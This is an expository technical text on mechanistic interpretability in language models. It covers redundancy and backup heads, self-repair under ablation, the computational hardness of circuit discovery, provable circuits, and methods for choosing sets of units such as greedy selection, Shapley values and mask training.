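Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this kind of redundancy in a real model, GPT-2 small. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, traces how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit (the model's raw score) was higher by 3.56 on average.

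Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads for this task. Three of them, which they call name mover heads, attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction. They found these heads with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along routes that reach the prediction without passing through another head, so the other heads' outputs stay the same.

They then ablated all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with the mean activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads copying the name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

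Before the ablation, these eight backup heads were already active, and only four resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the subject's name, and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

The MLPs showed a similar pattern. Performance stayed good when any one MLP after the first layer was ablated, but the model could not do the task when all eleven were ablated. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because eleven small losses could also add up to a failure.

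Checking how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour won't reveal missing backups. In the first toy case, a circuit containing only A performs perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore propose testing completeness by removing the same set of units from the circuit and the full model, then comparing how the two perform. If we remove A from both, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 1 through B, which shows that the circuit is missing a unit.

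Wang and colleagues' circuit passed the completeness test when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. But a greedy search found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers usually couldn't find a clear meaning in them. A smaller circuit without the backups came closer to the full model's performance, falling short by about 0.1 rather than 0.46, but it failed the completeness test much more easily.

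### Preemption

Mueller connects these findings to an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, either throw alone would have broken the bottle. Neither throw then passes the usual counterfactual test, under which the effect would not have happened without the cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw breaks the bottle and preempts Billy's, which would otherwise have broken it. Mueller classes backup heads as a case of preemption, in which the name movers correspond to Suzy's throw and the backup heads to Billy's.

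Ablation and restoring can give identical scores in overdetermination, where A and B both contribute all along, and in preemption, where B contributes only once A is ablated. The table for "either unit suffices" holds in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure what B itself contributes before and after she ablates A.

Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the preempting unit and miss the backup. But it would find the preempting unit only if the backup is imperfect. With a perfect backup, ablating the preempting unit leaves the output unchanged, so it matters that Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching.

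Preemption is still easier to search for than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate the units she has found and look again. With overdetermination, she may not have found any units to start from. More varied prompts can help. In one of Mueller's examples, a neuron for geographical terms and a neuron for political terms both promote country names. They look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but other questions would activate only one of them.

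Mueller argues that a fast search may miss units systematically, because some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others. That would make the omissions harder to accept in exchange for speed. It is uncertain how often this matters. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He notes that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected alone.

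### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter relative of Chinchilla trained without dropout. Compensation therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

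They used prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance by the change in the top answer's logit after ablating the layer, and by the layer's direct contribution, which is the amount its output adds to that logit through the residual stream. (These papers call it the "direct effect", but Vig and colleagues use that term for the influence that bypasses a unit.) Ablating a layer should lower the logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, because it can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers it lowered the logit by less.

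In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this increase after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers and factual prompts to single heads and ordinary text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

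self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit, and replacing its output removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they contributed most.

The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another, in which case ablation improved the prediction. For some heads with large contributions, the damage from ablation had no clear relation to the contribution. A fixed correction, such as doubling every measured effect, would therefore not recover a head's direct contribution.

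### What causes the repair

Some self-repair occurs even in the last layer of Pythia models, where no head or MLP comes after the ablated head. The cause is the final rescaling step, LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. Let L be the original logit, d the change in the head's direct contribution, and r = S/S′. Then:

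change in logit = (r − 1)L + rd

With L = 10, d = −0.5 and r = 1.02, the change is 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the activations of one head in Pythia-160M and measured r on the tokens where the head contributed most. It was above 1 on 91% of those tokens when the replacements came from other text, on 99% with mean activations, and on all of them with zeros. Averaged over heads in many layers, LayerNorm made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

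Another cause is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of the repair through erasure. For one head in Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the layer offset at least a tenth of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

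Neither cause fits Mueller's account of preemption, because no second unit takes over the ablated head's function. Low scores under ablation are therefore not enough to show that a model contains backup units.

Later work found that layers partly cancel each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing the output sometimes made the next layer push in the missing output's direction instead, most strongly in early layers. The researchers caution that complete removal puts the model in an abnormal state, and that this reversal may be a separate form of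 self-repair. GPT-2 was one of the two families where successive layers did not show this opposition, so this opposition can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

Rushing and Nanda still consider ablation good enough for many circuit studies because a few units usually have far larger effects than the rest, and partial repair won't hide them. A threshold is more likely to misclassify borderline units. Rushing and Nanda suggest reducing the distortion by avoiding zero ablation, holding the LayerNorm scale fixed, or patching single paths.

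### Measuring pairs

Self-repair shows that the effect of intervening on one unit can mislead. Researchers can measure the interaction between two units by intervening on both together and subtracting the effect of each alone. Yan and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small for all 630 pairs of the 36 heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, and for all 66 pairs of the 12 MLP layers. They used the gender-bias data from Vig and colleagues' study, with Winobias for the heads and the professions data for the MLPs.

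| Pairs | Joint effect minus sum of single effects (range of the colour scale) |
|---|---|
| Attention heads, Winobias | −0.0004 to 0.0048 |
| MLP layers, professions | −36.84 to 10.93 |

The deviations for heads are small. The largest is less than a twentieth of the 0.105 that Yan and colleagues report for the best single head on the same data. The deviations for MLP layers are much larger, up to about a third of the total effect of 112 that Vig and colleagues found for the professions.

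As in the gender study, part of the deviation may come from the metric, a ratio of probabilities minus 1. If two units with single effects e₁ and e₂ add on the logarithmic scale, then on a single prompt

joint effect = (1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) − 1

and the deviation from the sum is e₁e₂. Two heads with effects of 0.07 each would deviate by 0.0049 without interacting on the logarithmic scale. Two MLP layers with effects of 46 and −0.8 would deviate by −36.8. To separate interaction from scale, we would need the single effects for each pair, or the same measurement on logarithms, and the charts give neither.

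Yan and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to Syed and colleagues (2023), Hanna and colleagues (2024) and Shah and colleagues (2024), which they cite as finding that linear approximations work. They limit the disagreement to the models and metrics they tested. Their results for heads are close to additive, as were Vig and colleagues' sums over all heads. This is consistent with the backup name movers, which appeared on a different task after three heads were removed at once. The evidence against additivity is stronger for MLP layers, but each layer contains thousands of hidden neurons, and neither chart covers pairs of single neurons.

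## Why the combinations of neurons cannot all be tested

If units interact, their individual effects don't determine their combined effect, so a researcher may have to test them together. Mueller and colleagues allow a group of units to count as one mediator, which makes every set of neurons or heads a candidate. Even a small model has far too many sets to test them all.

### Counting the sets

To form a set, we decide for each unit whether it is in or out. With n units, these choices give 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^n sets. One of them is the empty set, which contains nothing to intervene on, so

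number of sets to test = 2^n − 1

Three units give seven sets: three single units, three pairs and one triple. Each extra unit roughly doubles the number.

The table shows how long the tests would take for GPT-2 small on one pair of prompts, at the 1,000 runs a second assumed earlier.

| Units per set | Sets of heads | Time | Sets of hidden neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 10 seconds | 679,458,816 | 8 days |
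| 3 | 487,344 | 8 minutes | 8.3 × 10^12 | 265 years |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 5 hours | 7.7 × 10^16 | 2.4 million years |
| 10 | 7.7 × 10^14 | 24,000 years | 1.3 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^28 years |
| Any number | 2.2 × 10^43 | 7 × 10^32 years | a number with 11,098 digits | |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. With 300 pairs of prompts, each of the times in the table is 300 times longer, so testing just the pairs of neurons would take six and a half years.

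The number of sets with exactly k units is

n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) / k!

When k is small, the number of sets of k units chosen from n is close to n^k / k!, which grows only polynomially with n. Doubling the number of units gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, while the total number of sets is roughly squared. It is therefore practical to test every pair or triple of heads.

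A faster computer rarely helps with much larger sets, because the number of sets grows roughly exponentially with their size. A computer a million times faster could test all the triples of neurons in about two hours and all the sets of four in two and a half years, but the sets of five would take 18,000 years. Researchers often look for even larger sets. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for indirect objects has 26 heads, and GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10^28 sets of that size. Researchers also don't know the right size in advance.

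### When the best set is easy to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, warn against concluding that a search is hard just because it has so many candidates. One of their counterexamples is the minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of roads that links a group of towns. Twenty towns can be linked without loops in 2.6 × 10^23 ways, but we can find the cheapest by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that doesn't close a loop. This works because the problem has enough structure that we can ignore nearly all the candidates.

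Additive effects provide the same kind of shortcut. If unit i has effect w_i alone, the effect of a set S is

f(S) = Σ_{i in S} w_i

If the effects are additive, the best set of k units is the k units with the largest w_i, because swapping any of them for another unit can't raise the sum. So 144 single tests are enough to find the best set of heads of every size. This method is called top-k selection.

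If units interact in pairs but not in larger groups, each pair adds a term w_ij to the sum. A researcher could then run 144 single tests and 10,296 pair tests in seconds and calculate the effect of any set of heads from the results. She still might not be able to find the best set of a given size. Suppose every w_i is 0 and every w_ij is either 0 or 1. A set of k units reaches the highest possible effect, k(k − 1)/2, only if all its pairs interact. Finding such a set is the clique problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

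### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection comes with a guarantee if returns diminish and adding a unit never lowers the effect. Returns diminish when a unit never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets.

Let OPT be the effect of the best set of k units, and let S be the set chosen so far. Adding all k units of the best set to S would bring the effect to at least OPT. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those units to S separately sum to at least OPT − f(S). At least one of them must therefore gain (OPT − f(S))/k or more, and greedy selection picks a unit at least as good. Each step thus closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. If the empty set has an effect of 0, then after k steps

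f(S) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT ≈ 0.63 × OPT

Choosing ten of 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 tests. The chosen set is at least 65% as good as the best of the 7.7 × 10^14 possible sets.

The result can fall as low as the bound. Suppose the metric counts how many of four prompts the model answers correctly. Restoring unit A fixes prompts 1 and 2, B fixes 3 and 4, and C fixes 2 and 3. Each unit alone fixes two prompts, so the method may start with C. Adding A or B then fixes only one more prompt, for a total of three out of four. This is 75% of what A and B achieve together, which equals the bound for k = 2.

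Whether returns diminish can depend on whether we restore units or ablate them. When either of two units is enough for a behaviour, returns diminish if we restore them and increase if we ablate them. When the behaviour needs both, the reverse is true. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ablation in a model with backup heads. In the earlier example with A, B and C, greedy ablation achieved only a tenth of the best possible drop.

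How hard it is to find a set of units depends on how they interact, and even increasing returns don't always make the search hard. Suppose a behaviour appears only when ten particular heads have all been restored, and restoring others does no harm. Restoring any one head alone has no effect. But a researcher can restore all 144 heads and then undo them one at a time, putting a head back if the behaviour disappears without it. After 144 tests, only the ten heads remain. The search would be hopeless if the metric changed only when one exact set was restored, because testing any other set would rule out only that set.

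### Circuit discovery as a computational problem

Adolfi and colleagues asked which searches are hard if we assume nothing about the interactions. They studied multilayer perceptrons whose hidden neurons output the larger of zero and their input, and whose final output is 0 or 1. A circuit is a subset of the neurons with the connections among them, and running it alone is equivalent to zero-ablating everything else.

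They call a search local if the circuit has to match the network on given inputs, often just one, and global if it has to match on every possible input. To sort the searches by difficulty, they use standard classes from computer science:

- **Polynomial time:** some algorithm solves the problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists call such problems tractable.
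- **NP:** a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For a local sufficient circuit, it only has to run the circuit and compare the outputs.
- **NP-hard:** the problem is at least as hard as everything in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve all NP problems quickly, and most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and also in NP.
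- **coNP:** a computer can quickly check a counterexample, which proves that the answer is no.
- **Σ₂ᵖ:** even checking a proposed solution may require a search. To confirm a global circuit for a network with 100 binary inputs, for example, one would have to rule out a mismatch on 1.3 × 10^30 inputs.

| What the researcher looks for | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: at most u neurons that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
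| Minimal sufficient circuit: the same, with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: at most k neurons, including at least one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ablation: at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: at most k neurons that switch the output to that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
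| Robustness: whether the output survives every removal of up to k neurons from a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit: a sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be indispensable | Polynomial time | Open |

A circuit found by a local search may match the model on a test set but fail on other inputs. Confirming that a circuit never fails, as a global search requires, can be much harder than finding one that passes the test. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful until researchers try it on other inputs.

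Counting circuits is hard too. A researcher might want to know how many sufficient circuits a network has, since a heuristic (a method without a guarantee) is more likely to find one if there are many. Adolfi and colleagues show that the local counting problems are complete for #P, the class of counting problems that corresponds to NP.

### Turning a clique into a circuit

The proof that sufficient circuits are hard to find uses the clique problem. Given a group of people and a list of who knows whom, are there k people who all know one another? Adolfi and colleagues translate any such question into a question about a network with four layers:

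1. One input neuron, which is on.
2. One neuron per person. The input switches all of them on.
3. One neuron per acquaintance. It receives a weight of 1 from each of the two people and has a bias of −1, so it switches on only if both are on.
4. One output neuron, which gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 acquaintance neurons are on.

For k = 3, the output needs three acquaintance neurons. If there are at least three acquaintances in all, the full network outputs 1, and we look for a circuit of at most eight neurons that also outputs 1. The input and output use two of the eight and the acquaintances use three, which leaves three neurons for people. Three people can have three acquaintances among them only if they all know one another, so such a circuit exists exactly when there is a clique of three people.

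The same argument works for every k, with a limit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. Because the translation is quick, a fast method for finding sufficient circuits in any network would also find cliques quickly, and the clique problem is NP-hard.

### What stays hard, and what becomes easy

Limiting the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, the size of its weights and the size of the circuit all at once doesn't make the search tractable in a useful sense. Adolfi and colleagues show this with the clique network, which has only four layers, one input, one output and no weight larger than 1, and in which the circuit's size depends only on k.

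The useful sense is "fixed-parameter tractable", which means that the number of steps may grow very fast with a small number such as k, but only as a fixed power of n. An algorithm with 2^k × n² steps would qualify, and would take about 21 million steps for ten of 144 heads. Testing every set of size k doesn't qualify, because it takes roughly n^k / k! steps, and the power of n rises with k. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm for finding sufficient circuits qualifies when the parameters are those limited in the clique network.

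Limiting both depth and width helps only because it limits the total number of neurons, which makes exhaustive search possible. The robustness check also becomes practical if the group of neurons is small. At 1,000 tests a second, a researcher can test all 1,048,575 non-empty subsets of 20 suspected backup neurons in about 17 minutes.

Accepting approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty either. Adolfi and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or as close to the smallest size as the user likes. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may sometimes fail, such as by giving a wrong answer or taking too long. All these results assume widely believed conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

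These results are compatible with the 63% guarantee because the two concern different problems. For greedy selection, we fixed the number of units, accepted a smaller effect than the best possible, and assumed diminishing returns. Adolfi and colleagues require the exact output, allow the circuit to be larger than the smallest possible, and assume nothing about interactions. They suggest approximating the output in future work, which would be closer to practice, since most researchers accept a circuit that reproduces most of the behaviour.

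There are two other ways around the difficulty. Any NP-complete search can be translated into a satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Solvers for such problems often work well in practice, although they can be very slow in the worst case. The other way is to look for a circuit that meets a weaker requirement, such as a quasi-minimal circuit.

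To find one, we remove neurons in some order until none are left. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so some removal along the way must break it. We test the network halfway through the sequence, keep the half that runs from a working network to a broken one, and repeat. With 36,864 neurons, this takes about 16 tests. The result is a working circuit and one neuron it can't do without. All its other neurons could be superfluous, though a good removal order, such as one based on gradients, can make the circuit smaller.

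Adolfi and colleagues suggest that common pruning methods actually find quasi-minimal circuits. Their example is an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues (2023) that removes components one at a time when doing so causes little damage. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

### What worst-case results mean for a trained transformer

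The proofs show that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm is both fast and correct on every network. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the results are also relevant to searches for neurons in language models, because transformers contain multilayer perceptrons. A researcher who claims that a fast method always finds the smallest circuit should therefore state her assumptions about the network.

But the clique network was not trained, and training might produce networks in which good circuits are easy to find, for example because there are many of them. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the evidence is against it, because existing methods often disagree or return unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weak, since different metrics or replacement values can also cause disagreement.

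The results also describe how the amount of computation grows as networks get larger, so they can't be used to work out how long a search takes in GPT-2 small. They treat neurons as the units and don't directly cover choosing among attention heads. The networks in the proofs have a binary output, whereas a language model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" can take any value. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that this last difference matters much, but they have not settled the question for every case.

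### Testing every circuit in a tiny network

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit and count how many work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They defined a circuit by its connections as well as its neurons. The network's 18 connections have 262,144 possible subsets.

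Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit on its own, and 85 circuits in this one network computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these 85 as logic gates such as AND and OR, and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers of their networks from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (a circuit together with one reading of it) rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts are too low, because the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. A network with five neurons per hidden layer has only 13 neurons in total, but its 40 connections have about 10^12 subsets, so it is difficult to search completely.

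Redundancy alone can produce such numbers. If either unit A or unit B is enough for a behaviour, then A, B, and both together are three sufficient circuits. A behaviour that needs at least one unit from each of ten such pairs has 3^10 = 59,049 sufficient circuits. Of these, 2^10 = 1,024 are minimal, with exactly one unit from each pair. These are all the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit would not single one out.

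The 85 circuits probably vary less than one would expect from so many. Méloux and colleagues required only that a circuit work, so one may contain another plus some parts that do nothing. But they report that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments.

The number of circuits also depended on training. Networks trained with noise added to the inputs had 29 working circuits on average, compared with 52 without noise. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations as the number of gates rose to four. Perhaps a language model, which has to do many things with the same units, has fewer spare circuits per task than these toy networks. But networks that saw some input combinations much more often than others tended to have more circuits, and in language some combinations of words are much more common than others.

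Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate the circuits only in its last part, which has three inputs and seven further neurons, and found 3,209 that worked there. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger model can have many circuits for one task, but the part they searched was tiny, and nobody can do the same count in a language model.

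How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. A researcher who wants to edit a model can use any circuit that gives the desired result without side effects. But a researcher who wants to explain the model can't call a circuit "the circuit for the task" just because it reproduces the behaviour, since another circuit might reproduce it too, but in a different way.

### Circuits with proofs

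A circuit that passes every test may still fail on an untested input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, address this with neural network verification, in which a program tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. They run the model and a copy of the circuit side by side, and the program proves that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance within that region.

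They offer two guarantees of this kind. With input robustness, the circuit matches the model on every image in a region around the chosen ones, such as all images in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. With patching robustness, the circuit keeps matching when the neurons outside it take any values that inputs from a region can produce. The second guarantee makes the result depend less on a single replacement value, such as zero or the mean.

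Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality, which they illustrate with a network that takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR. The components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Each pair of equal terms cancels, so the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | All six components |
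| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | The first three |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | The second and fourth |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | The first alone |

The first three components show why testing single removals is not enough. Removing either copy of x₁ alone changes the output, but removing both leaves x₂, the correct output.

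Stronger kinds of minimality usually take more checks. For n components, the halving method finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of n². The search needs fewer checks if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. A single pass that tries to remove each component once then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The XOR example isn't monotonic, because adding one copy of x₁ to the first component breaks the circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if they require both kinds of robustness and the patching region meets certain conditions, including that it contains the input region.

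Monotonicity also lets them calculate a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit. They look for small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one member. A working circuit therefore can't be smaller than the smallest set that includes a member of every group. In some runs, the circuit from the single pass was exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

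They tested the methods on small image-recognition networks. The components were neurons for handwritten digits (MNIST) and, for the other networks, convolutional filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The table compares their circuits with circuits found by checking only sampled inputs. All the circuits from the provable method are robust over the whole region.

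| Dataset | Sampling: average size | Sampling: robust circuits | Sampling: time | Provable: average size | Provable: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The provable circuits are at most about a quarter larger, but finding them took 2,000 to 18,000 times as long. For patching robustness, the average time ranged from about three minutes to an hour and a half. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found with zeros or means as replacement values passed this stricter test.

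The guarantees cover only the chosen regions and tolerance, and several different circuits could satisfy them. Current verifiers can't provide these guarantees for large language models because the networks are too large. Regions are also harder to define for text, because no token lies halfway between "key" and "keys". Researchers could define a region around the vectors that represent the tokens, but most points in it would not correspond to any prompt.

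## Choosing a set of units without testing every set

Researchers who want a good set of units have to settle for methods that test only a tiny fraction of the candidates. Yan and colleagues state the problem with a mask, which gives each of the N units a value m_i. The value is 1 if the researcher intervenes on the unit and 0 if she leaves it alone. She then looks for the mask with the largest joint effect ℓ(m), averaged over her prompts, among those that select at most S units:

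maximise ℓ(m) subject to Σ_i m_i ≤ S

The methods below differ in how many model runs they need and in which interactions they can miss.

### Top-k and greedy selection

Top-k selection keeps the S units with the largest individual effects. It needs only one sweep of N runs per pair of prompts, and the same ranking works for every S. Gradient estimates reduce this to a few runs. But top-k selection never intervenes on two units together, so it can't detect interactions between units.

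Greedy selection repeats the sweep after each choice, with the units chosen so far still overwritten. To choose S units it needs

N + (N − 1) + … + (N − S + 1) = NS − S(S − 1)/2 runs

Greedy selection of 40% of the heads in GPT-2 medium (153 of 384) takes about 47,000 runs, compared with 384 for top-k selection. Greedy selection of 5% of the 9,216 MLP output coordinates in GPT-2 small takes 4.1 million runs. Yan and colleagues' top-k sweep of those coordinates took about three hours, so greedy selection would take nearly two months at the same speed.

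Greedy selection accounts for the units already chosen, but it can still miss two units that matter only together. It also never drops an early unit, even if later choices make it unnecessary.

### Pruning connections one by one

ACDC, the pruning algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, removes connections rather than units. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution to the input of a single later head while every other component still receives the original. As Mueller and colleagues describe it, the search works backwards from the output, first finding the components with a large effect on it, then the components that affect those, and so on. It drops connections whose removal changes the result by less than a chosen threshold.

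GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections if we count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately and treat each MLP as one component. Testing each one once takes that many runs per pair of prompts. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

Pruning handles backups better than a sweep of single ablations. Suppose either of two connections is enough for a behaviour. ACDC removes the first one it tests, since nothing changes, and then keeps the second. The behaviour survives, but the order of testing decides which connection ends up in the circuit. The threshold also lets small errors accumulate, since a thousand removals that each add 0.001 to the error can together add 1.

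### Averaging over random orders

Top-k selection measures a unit's effect when no other unit has changed. A unit's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average effect over all orders in which a researcher could change the units one at a time. 144 heads have too many orders to test them all, but a researcher can estimate the value from a sample. Each order takes 144 runs, so 200 orders take 28,800 runs.

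In the earlier example with A, B and C, ablating A matters only if B has already been ablated, which happens in half the orders. The same is true of B, so A and B each score 0.5, while C scores 0.1. The two highest-scoring units are therefore the pair that both top-k and greedy selection missed. With 200 sampled orders, the standard error on A's score is about 0.035.

A Shapley value is still one number per unit, so it can't show which units interact, or how. Two units get 0.5 each if either can produce the full effect alone, and also if the effect requires both. If any one of ten units can produce the full effect alone, each gets 0.1, the same as C.

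*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which Shapley-based scores predicted a model's output worse than a constant guess. These tests show that adding up one score per unit can predict a subset's effect poorly, but the units were parts of the input, such as words, so the result may not carry over to attention heads.

### Assuming that few interactions matter

With N units, we can write the effect of any subset S exactly as a sum with one term for every possible group T:

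f(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

The coefficient F(T) measures how much the group T matters as a group. There are 2^N coefficients, but if nearly all are close to zero, a researcher can estimate the others from far fewer than 2^N runs. *SPEX* (2025) uses this assumption to find interactions without listing them all. According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to learn interactions among up to five of 100 units.

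ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it makes a further assumption, that a large group matters only if smaller groups inside it matter too. Butler and colleagues found this pattern among words and image patches. They then applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions on US history:

1. Take the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers and draw 5,000 random subsets.
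2. For each subset, set the other heads' outputs to zero, scale up what remains to compensate, and measure accuracy on 120 questions.
3. Fit a proxy, here a collection of small decision trees, that predicts accuracy from the subset.
4. Read the largest coefficients off the proxy, and use them to calculate the best subset of a given size.
5. Test that subset on the remaining 111 questions.

The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. The experiment covered early, middle and late layers. The chosen subsets had higher test accuracy than both the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size and subsets chosen with LASSO, a regression that assumes additive effects. With only 111 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about four points, so small differences between methods mean little. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for more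 of the variation in deeper layers.

In simulations where groups of five units mattered but their subgroups did not, the decision trees did badly. Using random subsets also limits what the method can learn. Each subset contains about half the heads. If a behaviour needs ten particular heads, only about five of the 5,000 subsets will include them all, and if it needs twenty, probably none will.

### Training a mask

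In all these methods, the number of runs grows with the number of units. Mask training avoids this by letting m_i take any value between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust all the values at once. For a value in between, the model uses a mixture of the unit's own activation and its activation on the other prompt:

mixed activation = (1 − m_i) z_i + m_i z_i(x′)

Here z_i already reflects the changes to earlier units. In their experiments on heads, Yan and colleagues mix attention weights. Their algorithm works as follows.

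1. Set every m_i to 0.5.
2. Run the model on both versions of a batch of prompts and store the activations.
3. Run it again with the mixed activations and calculate the loss.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for every m_i, update all the values, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
5. After each pass through the data, count the values above 0.5. Stop when at most S are left, and intervene fully on those units.

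The loss, which the algorithm minimises, is

L = 1/(1 + ℓ(m)) + λ₁ Σ m_i + λ₂ Σ m_i(1 − m_i)

The first term is a transformed version of the gender-bias metric. The original metric and its gradients have no upper limit, which makes training unstable. The transformation maps an effect of 0 to 1, an effect of 1 to 0.5 and an effect of 99 to 0.01, so the term stays between 0 and 1 for any positive effect.

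The other two terms are the penalty. The λ₁ term charges for every unit selected, while the λ₂ term is largest at m_i = 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, a pair of values from one of the experiments, a fully selected unit costs 0.0001 and a half-selected one costs 0.0003. The slope of the penalty is

λ₁ + λ₂(1 − 2m_i)

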